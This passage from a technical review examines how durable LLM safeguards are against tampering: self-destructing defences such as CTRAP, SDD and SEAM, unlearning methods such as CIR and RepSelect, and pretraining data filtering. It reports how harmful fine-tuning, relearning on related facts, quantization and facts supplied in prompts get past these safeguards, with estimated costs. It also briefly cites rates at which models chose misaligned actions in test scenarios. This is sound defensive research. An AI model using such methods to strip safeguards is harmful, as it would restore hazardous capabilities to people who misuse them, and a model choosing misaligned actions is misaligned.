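The example gradients show why training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data may neither make a model harmful nor make it collapse. If a fifth of the data is harmful, the combined gradient is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−2, 1) = (−1.4, 0.8). A step of size 0.1 then lowers the benign loss by 0.36 and raises the harmful loss by 0.14. The harmless examples offset both the damage the harmful ones do to the model's abilities and the harmful behavior they teach. A company with a few harmful examples in a large training set would therefore be unlikely to make its model collapse.

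After fine-tuning on harmless data, CTRAP's average accuracy was the same as the ordinary model's on GSM8K (40.7%), slightly higher on film reviews and slightly lower on news topics. Although the GSM8K averages were equal, CTRAP scored 3.0 points lower on Qwen2-7B and 3.1 points higher on Gemma2-9B. These scores were taken after training on each task, so they don't measure how much general ability CTRAP removes at release.

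### SDD and independent tests

SDD barely changed measured general capability at release. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU was 46.4% before SDD and 47.0% after, and further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations raised it to 49.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful data lowered it to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended model's replies received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with none of the SDD model's.

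Chen and colleagues give no MMLU score for the undefended model after harmful fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the drop to 29.3% was due to SDD. Wang and colleagues found that undefended Llama-2-7B lost little ability under their attacks, which suggests that SDD contributed, though the two groups used different data and settings.

Hossain and colleagues applied SDD to three newer models, with their usual 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. On two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning was within 0.04 of the undefended level. An attacker could therefore make either model harmful without causing the collapse that SDD relies on. These tests used the settings from the original SDD paper, and SDD might do better with settings chosen for these models.

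Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, SDD and four other defences, but not SEAM. They fine-tuned protected versions of four models on harmful data for longer than the usual evaluations do. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. Under the strongest of three attack settings, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

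In some of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose only as general capability fell, which is a partial success for a self-destructive defence. Still, Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. They argue that each method protects against a limited model of the attacker, and that nothing maintains the protection once training has moved the weights far enough. This fits the gradient calculation, in which the developer controls the angle between the gradients only near the released weights.

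A safeguard triggered by training also does not activate when someone changes a model's behaviour without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such changes substantially increased harmful replies from a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

### Legitimate training close to the harmful domain

A hospital might fine-tune a model on toxicology reports, or a security company on descriptions of malware. Some of this text resembles what an attacker would use, and the user's intentions don't affect the gradients.

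Suppose that the toxicology reports have the gradient (1, 1), while g_h and g_b are still (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The dot product with g_b is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the general benign loss by 0.1, and the hospital's model gets worse at general benign tasks as it improves at toxicology. The same step lowers the harmful loss by 0.1, which weakens the safeguard. If the reports had the gradient (−1, 1) instead, the general benign loss would fall by 0.3 and the harmful loss would rise by 0.1. Finding out which case applies to a particular model and dataset requires measurement.

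In the closest test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, paired with helpful answers. The SEAM model's average capability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, almost matching the undefended model's 52.6%. On XSTest, its refusals of safe prompts fell from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of unsafe ones. The undefended model's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 100% to 90%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore eroded SEAM's safeguard less than the undefended model's, as the symmetry of the dot product would predict.

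This is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which cause much less collapse in SEAM models than full fine-tuning does. Even with purely harmful data, two such runs left average capability at about 48%. Capability did rise on the sensitive prompts and fall on the harmful data, so SEAM responded somewhat differently to the two. A hospital that updated all the weights on clinical text could get a different result.

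Sensitive-sounding questions are also a poor substitute for specialist documents. A question about how to kill a computer process shares only a word with harmful requests, while a malware analysis may share most of its technical content with them. The harmless tasks in the other two studies were even less related to hazards. Yi and colleagues used film reviews, news topics and school mathematics, and Chen and colleagues used general conversations.

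Stopping attackers conflicts with sparing specialists, because a developer can't list every kind of harmful data in advance and needs the collapse to extend to data that the safety training did not include. SEAM's collapse does extend to such data. Wang and colleagues trained it on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with the other categories in the same collection. Capability fell to 26.6% under the strongest attack, the same as when the training had covered every category. The more kinds of data trigger the collapse, the more likely they are to include a toxicologist's reports or a security analyst's notes.

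## Whether a safeguard that does less damage can be harder to remove

TAR makes a model resistant to tampering but lowers its general ability, while a self-destructing model loses its abilities only when someone attacks it. CIR filters each unlearning update to spare unrelated knowledge. In their work on it, Sondej and Yang argue that tamper resistance doesn't require lowering general ability. In their view, fine-tuning easily undoes any forgetting caused by damage to general ability, so avoiding that damage sacrifices little or no durability.

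### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Crude unlearning mostly changes directions in the activations that hazardous and harmless texts share, such as one for the word "virus". This damages general ability.
2. Harmless text on related subjects uses the same directions, so fine-tuning on it repairs them.
3. The hazardous facts are still in the weights, and the model can use them again once the shared directions work.
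4. Forgetting that came from damage therefore disappears under fine-tuning. Only forgetting that left the shared directions intact survives.

In the earlier example with 1,000 forget texts, unlearning raised the loss on each text by 1,001 units, 1,000 of which came from the shared part c. Fine-tuning that restores c removes those 1,000 units on every text, including texts the attacker doesn't have.

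Now suppose the developer removes c from each activation before computing the update. The loss on each forget text rises by only 1 unit, and the loss on a harmless text whose activation is just c doesn't change. The developer can then make the update 1,001 times larger to get the original amount of forgetting without damaging c. An attacker could still offset the forgetting by pushing c past its original value, because all the texts in the example have the same output gradient. Real facts have different answers, so a single shared change is less likely to restore them all.

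The fourth step implies that damage does not make a safeguard more durable, not that it makes the safeguard weaker. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy on hazardous questions from 60% to 40% without damaging the model, and then to 26% with damage. By this argument, an attack brings accuracy back to 40%. A developer who had stopped at 40% would have an equally durable safeguard and a better model.

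The spillover from the Paris fact to the Madrid fact supports the first step. For the second, Sondej and colleagues compared unlearning updates with a simulated attacker's update in their work on RepSelect. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the part of each update that lay in the directions they analysed and measured how much of it fell in the 50 directions along which hazardous biology texts vary most. The share was 34% for the attacker and between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods. Attacks and unlearning therefore change many of the same directions, although this doesn't prove that the overlap is why attacks restore the facts.

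Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can clearly restore unlearned knowledge in image classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50% after unlearning, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images, so the model could not have learned the answers from the retain set.

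The evidence from language models is less clear. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods, but raised MMLU accuracy for only one of them, GradDiff. If fine-tuning worked by repairing general damage, MMLU accuracy should probably have risen for the others too, unless the damage was mostly in subjects that MMLU rarely covers. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or garbled text.

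### Recovering facts the attacker doesn't have

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on the forgotten facts may simply be teaching them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using independent facts. For example, learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They unlearned a set of these facts, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the unlearning had removed the facts from the weights, accuracy on the rest should have stayed low.

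Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training: dates of historical events, MMLU questions, and a deduplicated version of WMDP. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached with the same fine-tuning.

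That figure isn't corrected for guessing, but most of the knowledge had still come back. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

Two further tests support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for fictional people and fine-tuned a model on four fifths of them. The model had never seen any of the birthdays before, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the facts were close to independent. In the second, they taught a model birthdays in the first half of its layers and unlearned them only in the second half, so the model certainly still contained them. Its accuracy was 35% after unlearning, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%.

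Facts a model learns through fine-tuning may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then removed them with ordinary unlearning methods. Fine-tuning recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, but recovery was still high after RMU. Tests that insert facts and then remove them can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

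The damage argument can explain how training on one fact brings back another, since both depend on the same broken directions. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any damage to general knowledge, is that unlearning teaches the model not to answer certain kinds of questions and fine-tuning reverses this. Roger gives roughly this explanation in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, where he writes that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer.

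Both explanations fit another of Deeb and Roger's results. They increased the strength of RMU on historical dates until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates, so severe damage had done little to make the unlearning durable.

### Fifty runs and a 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang tested the link between damage and durability in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. In each run, they recorded the model's WMDP accuracy when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack restored some of the lost accuracy, but at most to the level recorded at the 0.1% point, so it reversed only the unlearning done after that point.

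If the loss starts at 2, a 0.1% rise takes it to 2.002 and lowers the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 0.2%. A 3% rise would lower that probability by about 6%. The smaller change would probably not show up in MMLU scores.

Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held. The result is less impressive for this reason, because a lower threshold is always easier to satisfy. At a threshold of zero, the rule would mean only that an attack can't make the model better at WMDP than it was before unlearning. The result is informative only to the extent that a lot of forgetting happened before the 0.1% point, and new runs would be a better test of the exact number.

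Timing is another possible explanation. Damage builds up during a run, so updates made after the threshold also come later, and later updates could be fragile for some other reason. While developing RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs produced more forgetting before an attack but less afterwards. They suggest that later updates are less robust than earlier ones, which fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding damage early in some runs and preventing it late in others.

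Sondej and Yang also use the 0.1% threshold to explain Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, which they attribute to a 5% allowance for higher retain loss. But Deeb and Roger's limit was a 5% fall in accuracy on retain questions, not a rise in loss, so it isn't clear how far past the threshold their models were.

### Three filters for unlearning updates

RMU and circuit breakers let the forget loss disturb harmless activations and use a retain loss to pull them back. Sondej, Yang and their collaborators have developed three methods that instead change the update itself before it does damage. In the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) describe the aim as "not breaking in the first place". They reason that pre-training has already tuned the weights at great expense, so finding and repairing everything that a careless update breaks would take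 a lot of computation.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes one gradient for unlearning and another for performance on retain text, and changes a weight only if the two gradients have the same sign for that weight. Suppose that for three weights the unlearning gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, 4, −2). An ordinary unlearning step of size η would raise the retain loss by 7η. The signs agree only for the first weight, so MUDMAN uses (3, 0, 0), and the retain loss falls by 3η. This step makes 9/14 as much progress on unlearning as the ordinary step.

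MUDMAN uses a running average of the retain gradient over many batches, because a single batch gives a poor estimate of what an update might break. It also simulates an attack, as TAR does, and takes the unlearning gradient from the attacked copy. It still trains on retain text at every step. Adding a penalty on changes to the activations gave no improvement in tests on a very small model.

MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR after fine-tuning, and the sign filter accounted for most of the gain. But the comparison used models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and Sondej and colleagues removed TAR's first phase to match their own set-up. The result doesn't show how MUDMAN would compare with the full version of TAR on an 8-billion-parameter model.

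**CIR** filters directions. For each MLP block that it trains, the program records the incoming activations and the output gradients on forget text. It finds their averages and the directions along which they vary most, called principal components. If a′ is an activation after removal of the part along the average, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal components, the filtered activation is

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · vᵢ) vᵢ.

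The program filters the gradients in the same way and multiplies the two filtered vectors to get the weight update. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. In the example with 1,000 texts, this filter would remove c.

CIR treats directions common to many texts as irrelevant to what it is removing. This is reasonable for a rare fact about one virus, but less so for a tendency such as deceptiveness, because the harmful directions may themselves be common. Sondej and Yang leave that problem to future work.

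CIR is the only one of the three methods that still uses anchoring. After each unlearning step, it can train on retain text with the penalty ‖h − h_ref‖, the same unsquared distance that circuit breakers use. The filter prevents most of the damage, and the anchoring limits the rest.

RepSelect weakens the common directions instead of removing them. It adds up the weight gradients over the whole forget set and finds the 512 strongest directions in the total. It then multiplies each one by the ratio of the weakest direction's strength to its own, so a direction 50 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 is reduced to a fiftieth. RepSelect applies this filter to both the activation and gradient sides, then makes a single update.

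RepSelect also trains a temporary adapter on the forget set, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour while the gradients are computed. The adapter matters little for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, which the model already displays, but more for tendencies that the model normally suppresses. The tested version doesn't train on retain text and has no anchor. It uses closeness to the original model only to limit the size of the update.

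### CIR's results

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with their short-sentence forget sets, which cover 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They chose questions that had short answers and that the model answered better than chance. As in Deeb and Roger, the attacker trained the model on some of the facts and the researchers tested it on others.

Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither GradDiff nor circuit breakers lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They therefore allowed those two methods a 3% rise and tuned them again. The claim that CIR does 30 times less damage is based on these two limits.

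Even with the larger allowance, the better of the two competing methods lowered accuracy after an attack by only an eightieth as much as CIR in biology and a thirtieth as much in cybersecurity. The ratios are this large because the competing methods barely lowered accuracy at all. Accuracy can fall by at most about 75 points before reaching chance, so an eightieth of CIR's reduction is less than one point.

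Anchoring contributed substantially. Without any retain training, but with the same 0.1% limit, accuracy after the attack was higher, at 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity.

Sondej and Yang found that letting CIR raise the loss by up to 1% in the cybersecurity test hardly lowered accuracy after the attack, as the threshold would predict. This may be because accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. They reply that the probability of generating the harmful answer kept falling during unlearning, so the model was still changing, but the extra forgetting didn't last.

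### A second group's results

A different group tested CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, again with Llama-3.1-8B and independent facts. They applied it to RMU and to the "MLP loss", which Sondej and Yang designed for CIR and which pushes each MLP block's output away from its original direction. This is a partial replication of CIR's results, without the 50-run experiment. All figures in the table are percentages. "Target accuracy" is the score on the questions the method was supposed to make the model forget.

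| Subject and method | Rise in Wikipedia loss | MMLU | Target accuracy before attack | Target accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no unlearning | 0 | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| Biology, MLP loss | 36.4 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Biology, MLP loss + CIR | 0.1 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Biology, RMU | 30.0 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Biology, RMU + CIR | 1.0 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| Cybersecurity, no unlearning | 0 | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
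| Cybersecurity, MLP loss | 13.2 | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP loss + CIR | 0.1 | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Historical dates, RMU | 20.4 | 56.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Historical dates, RMU + CIR | 10.2 | 57.1 | 30.7 | 37.4 |

With the MLP loss, CIR preserved more general capability and made the safeguard harder to remove in both hazardous subjects. In biology, accuracy after an attack was 29.7% with CIR and 58.8% without it, and MMLU was six points higher with CIR. In cybersecurity, the attack still recovered 17 points of accuracy with CIR.

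The RMU results support the argument less well. In biology, CIR reduced the rise in loss from 30% to 1% and raised MMLU by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy after an attack by only 2 points. That could be because 1% is still ten times Sondej and Yang's threshold, but this doesn't explain the result for historical dates, where RMU with CIR raised the loss by 10% and the attack recovered less than 7 points. The threshold rule could hold there only if nearly all the forgetting happened before the loss had risen 0.1%.

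### Damage as a cause or a symptom

The same study offers an explanation in which damage isn't what makes unlearning fragile. In a simplified model of training, the share of an unlearning change that fine-tuning reverses along direction k is about

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If c σₖ² T is 3 for a strong direction, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change along it. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%.

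Strong directions are also the ones the model uses most on harmless text, so changing them damages general ability. The damage and the fragility would then have the same cause. Unlearning would be fragile when it changes directions that fine-tuning can quickly restore, even if nobody measured any damage.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests adding a second filter to CIR that removes the strongest directions from the activations before computing the loss. In cybersecurity, the filter lowered accuracy after an attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of weaker or random directions instead gave accuracies of 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. Wikipedia loss rose by 0.1% in every case, so this measure of damage could not have predicted which safeguard would last longest.

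Developers should be careful about treating low damage as a sign that a safeguard is durable. Circuit breakers lowered capability scores by less than a point on average in their inventors' tests, yet failed under fine-tuning. A retain loss can repair a model's activations on harmless text without changing which directions the forget loss used.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* suggests instead that gentle unlearning is especially fragile, because methods designed to preserve general ability make only small changes to the weights and compressing the model can bring the knowledge back. RepSelect is a counterexample. After unlearning with RepSelect, the model gave correct answers to hazardous biology questions a probability of 2.0%. The probability was 1.9% after Sondej and colleagues compressed the model by rounding its weights to four bits.

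### RepSelect's budget sweep

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five sets of hazardous knowledge or unwanted behaviour. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions on Wikipedia text, and limited it to 0.01 for every method. They measured safety by the average probability of each token in the harmful answer after fine-tuning, where lower is safer. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability at least four times as much as the best of five other methods. For Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology, the probability was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with the best competing method and 3.8% with RepSelect.

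The main figures are averages of the best ten of 30 trials, chosen by the same score being reported. This makes every method look better than it would in a typical trial, but RepSelect's lead was also large at the median.

They then varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on the same model and subject, and the safeguard was more durable when more damage was allowed. After an attack, the answer probability was 7.7% under the tightest limit and 0.5% under the loosest. MMLU accuracy was 71.3% for the original model and stayed between 68.7% and 70.4% for limits up to 0.03, but fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. After correcting for guessing, the last two figures are losses of 21% and 47% of the original model's margin above chance.

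This seems to contradict Sondej and Yang's finding that forgetting beyond a 0.1% rise in loss doesn't last. KL limits can be roughly converted to rises in loss, because on text that resembles the original model's predictions, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence. If the loss starts at 2, a KL limit of 0.003 corresponds to a rise of about 0.15%, and 0.3 to about 15%. Nearly the whole sweep would then lie beyond the 0.1% threshold, yet the extra forgetting survived the attack. The conversion is only approximate, since predictions can change without raising the loss on the particular words in a text.

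Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. A multiple-choice score stops falling near 25%, while the probability of an answer can keep falling towards zero. CIR's extra unlearning may have had lasting effects that accuracy scores couldn't capture. The methods also differ in where they do damage. RepSelect avoids the strongest shared directions, so the damage it does under a loose limit may be harder for an attacker to repair.

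At the loosest limit, general collapse probably also makes the safeguard harder to remove. The model has lost nearly half of its measured knowledge, and a short attack using biology facts may not restore that knowledge.

The sweep is therefore strong evidence that more damage can sometimes make a safeguard stronger. But it also supports the idea that a well-aimed update can provide much of the durability with little damage. Under the tightest limit, RepSelect achieved 9.1 of the 16.3 points of reduction it reached under the loosest. Its 7.7% under the tightest limit was also better than the result of any competing method at any limit, all of which stayed above 11.0%.

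The results also show that methods with equal KL divergence can harm users to different degrees. At the loosest KL limit, the competing methods kept MMLU between 68% and 72%, while RepSelect reduced it to 49.4%. A developer who chose RepSelect's limit from KL divergence alone could accept a much larger loss of knowledge than intended.

The main comparison, at a limit of 0.01, showed no sign of such a loss. Sondej and colleagues had the models continue passages of ordinary biology text and measured word overlap with the real continuations. RepSelect scored 30.8% and the original model 31.3%. On hazardous questions, overlap with the correct answers after an attack was 16.9% for RepSelect and 28.3% for the original. The continuation test is useful because it makes the models write text and covers harmless biology, though word overlap is a weak measure of whether a continuation is correct.

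### Small fact sets and limited attackers

These experiments remove a few hundred facts at a time, and the durability tests use even fewer. Sondej and Yang reserved a fifth of their questions for development and tested durability on a fifth of the remainder, which left about 33 cybersecurity questions and 22 biology questions, compared with 95 biology questions in RepSelect's test. Some cybersecurity answers were also easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore have been better guessing.

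Removing more facts could make damage harder to avoid. A layer with 4,096 numbers in its activations has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a developer removed 50,000 facts, the directions for those facts would have to overlap with each other and probably with those of harmless facts. Nobody has shown that CIR or RepSelect keeps its advantage at that scale.

The attacker in these tests has related facts but not the ones the researchers test. This is a good way to find out whether unlearning removed knowledge, but a real attacker might have textbooks or papers that contain the missing facts. Fine-tuning on those could reteach the model the subject, however cleanly the developer had removed it. In TAR's tests, the attacker can train on a broad collection of hazardous text, so TAR's scores aren't comparable with CIR's or RepSelect's.

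Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect against attackers who knew how it worked, and those attacks recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. They also found that RepSelect was much less effective at removing behaviour than at removing knowledge. In one test on answers about animal abuse, the probability of each token after fine-tuning was only about 13% lower than it had been originally. These reductions add up over a long answer, but a model could still express the same idea in other words.

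In a comment on the MUDMAN progress report, Roger questioned whether the attacks had trained for long enough. He also expected defences that simulate attacks to be weak against other attacks. For high-stakes uses, he thought it more promising to remove a large amount of information from the weights with random noise, which heavily damages the model at first, and then rely on further training to restore the wanted abilities. Sondej and colleagues think this kind of retraining can be useful when a developer can afford it, but they still want the earlier unlearning to be selective, because a damaged model would pass its faults on to the model trained on its outputs.

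## Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

RMU, TAR and CIR all start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data before training begins. This needs no forget loss, activation penalty or reference checkpoint, because the model trains in the ordinary way on the remaining text. Filtering also avoids the risk that unlearning updates will damage harmless knowledge, but the model misses whatever harmless knowledge the removed text contained.

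*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, then compared the models' knowledge and resistance to fine-tuning.

### The filter and its compute cost

A program first searches each document for 6,178 biological terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract these terms from papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of the terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training data.

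A small classifier then estimates the probability that each flagged document contains knowledge related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document that scored above about 1%. Building the classifier and running both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final phase, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The "strong" filter rejects every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the web text and 9.4% from the final phase. The "weak" filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every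 model trained on the same number of tokens.

### Scores with and without filtering

Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a version of the test that doesn't show the model the options. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers and takes the most probable one as its choice, so random guessing still scores 25%.

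The table shows the results in per cent. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
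| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

With the options hidden, all three filtered models scored close to guessing. Their averages on the four general tests ranged from 0.5 points below the unfiltered model's to 1.8 points above it. The gains came mostly from LAMBADA, and there is no obvious reason why training on less virology would make a model seven points better at finishing a passage. Each row is a single model, so chance differences between training runs may explain gaps of this size. They may also explain the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU, which is about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. TAR lowered MMLU by more than 10 points.

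These models had less capability to lose than Llama, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72%. They also didn't test longer written answers, the kind of test that exposed TAR's collapse. Rathi and Radford (2026) did test such answers in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using smaller models (up to 1.8 billion parameters) trained on data with medical text filtered out. Another language model graded the answers. The largest filtered models wrote much worse answers to medical questions but showed no major loss on general instructions.

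### The fine-tuning budget

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. According to their survey, earlier attempts to recover such knowledge from large language models used at most 3,000 steps. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted their fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as unfiltered models with circuit breakers.

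The contrast became clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' level of hazardous knowledge did not change. One would expect this if the circuit breakers had only hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

The filter may be inexpensive to undo, even though it resisted 10,000 steps of further training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the same experiment as showing that restoring the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. They estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs around $50. The University of Oxford quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities,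 even after further training attempts". That is too strong if the safeguard can be undone for about $50. In the paper itself, O'Brien and colleagues accept that 305 million tokens is not a very large amount.

They expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless stand-in. How hard the data is to collect depends on the subject, and most of the relevant viral protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins from the training data of models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Performance on other proteins barely changed, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance on viral proteins for less than $80, even in a model with 3 billion parameters.

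*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of the 305-million-token budget in Deep Ignorance. The two figures measure different things, because a model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which wouldn't help it much with exam questions. The models and filters also differed. Still, the gap is a reason not to quote 305 million tokens as the general strength of filtering.

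Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered data, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The ordinary training in between can repair damage to other abilities, so this method doesn't need a reference checkpoint either. The table gives results for models with a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on correct exam answers was than for an unfiltered model.

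| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER multiplied the amount of fine-tuning by 20, while RMU, applied after training, raised it by only half. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest, 113-million-parameter models. But two million tokens is a small amount of text, and nobody has tested DETER at the scale of Deep Ignorance.

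### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A model can use a fact supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Someone who connects a filtered model to a search engine could therefore supply whatever missing information the search engine can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could also read the search results without the model's help.

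Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts and more resistant to prompts that contain example questions and answers. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, although circuit breakers require the retain loss and reference checkpoint that filtering avoids. No model, even with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning when the researchers also supplied the relevant text.

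O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a filtered model false information about biological threats. This often raised its score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Filtering seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. A model needs specific texts to learn how a virus replicates, but it can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was more susceptible to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that filtering out most discussion of AI systems lowered the rate at which a model chose misaligned actions in test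 scenarios from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to unfiltered data lowered it to 9%.

### Where the cost moves

Filtering adds less than 1% to the computation if a developer is about to train a model anyway, but a developer who already has a model would have to train a new one from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that one of their models took about 15,600 hours on H100 processors, and Tice and colleagues give about 20,000 hours for similar models. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, 15,600 hours would cost about $62,000, over a thousand times their estimate for undoing the filter. Larger models cost far more to train.

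A mistake in the filter is expensive for the same reason. A developer who finds a flaw in an unlearning method can change the settings and rerun it, perhaps within hours. If a filter misses an important group of documents or removes too many useful ones, the developer may not notice until after training.

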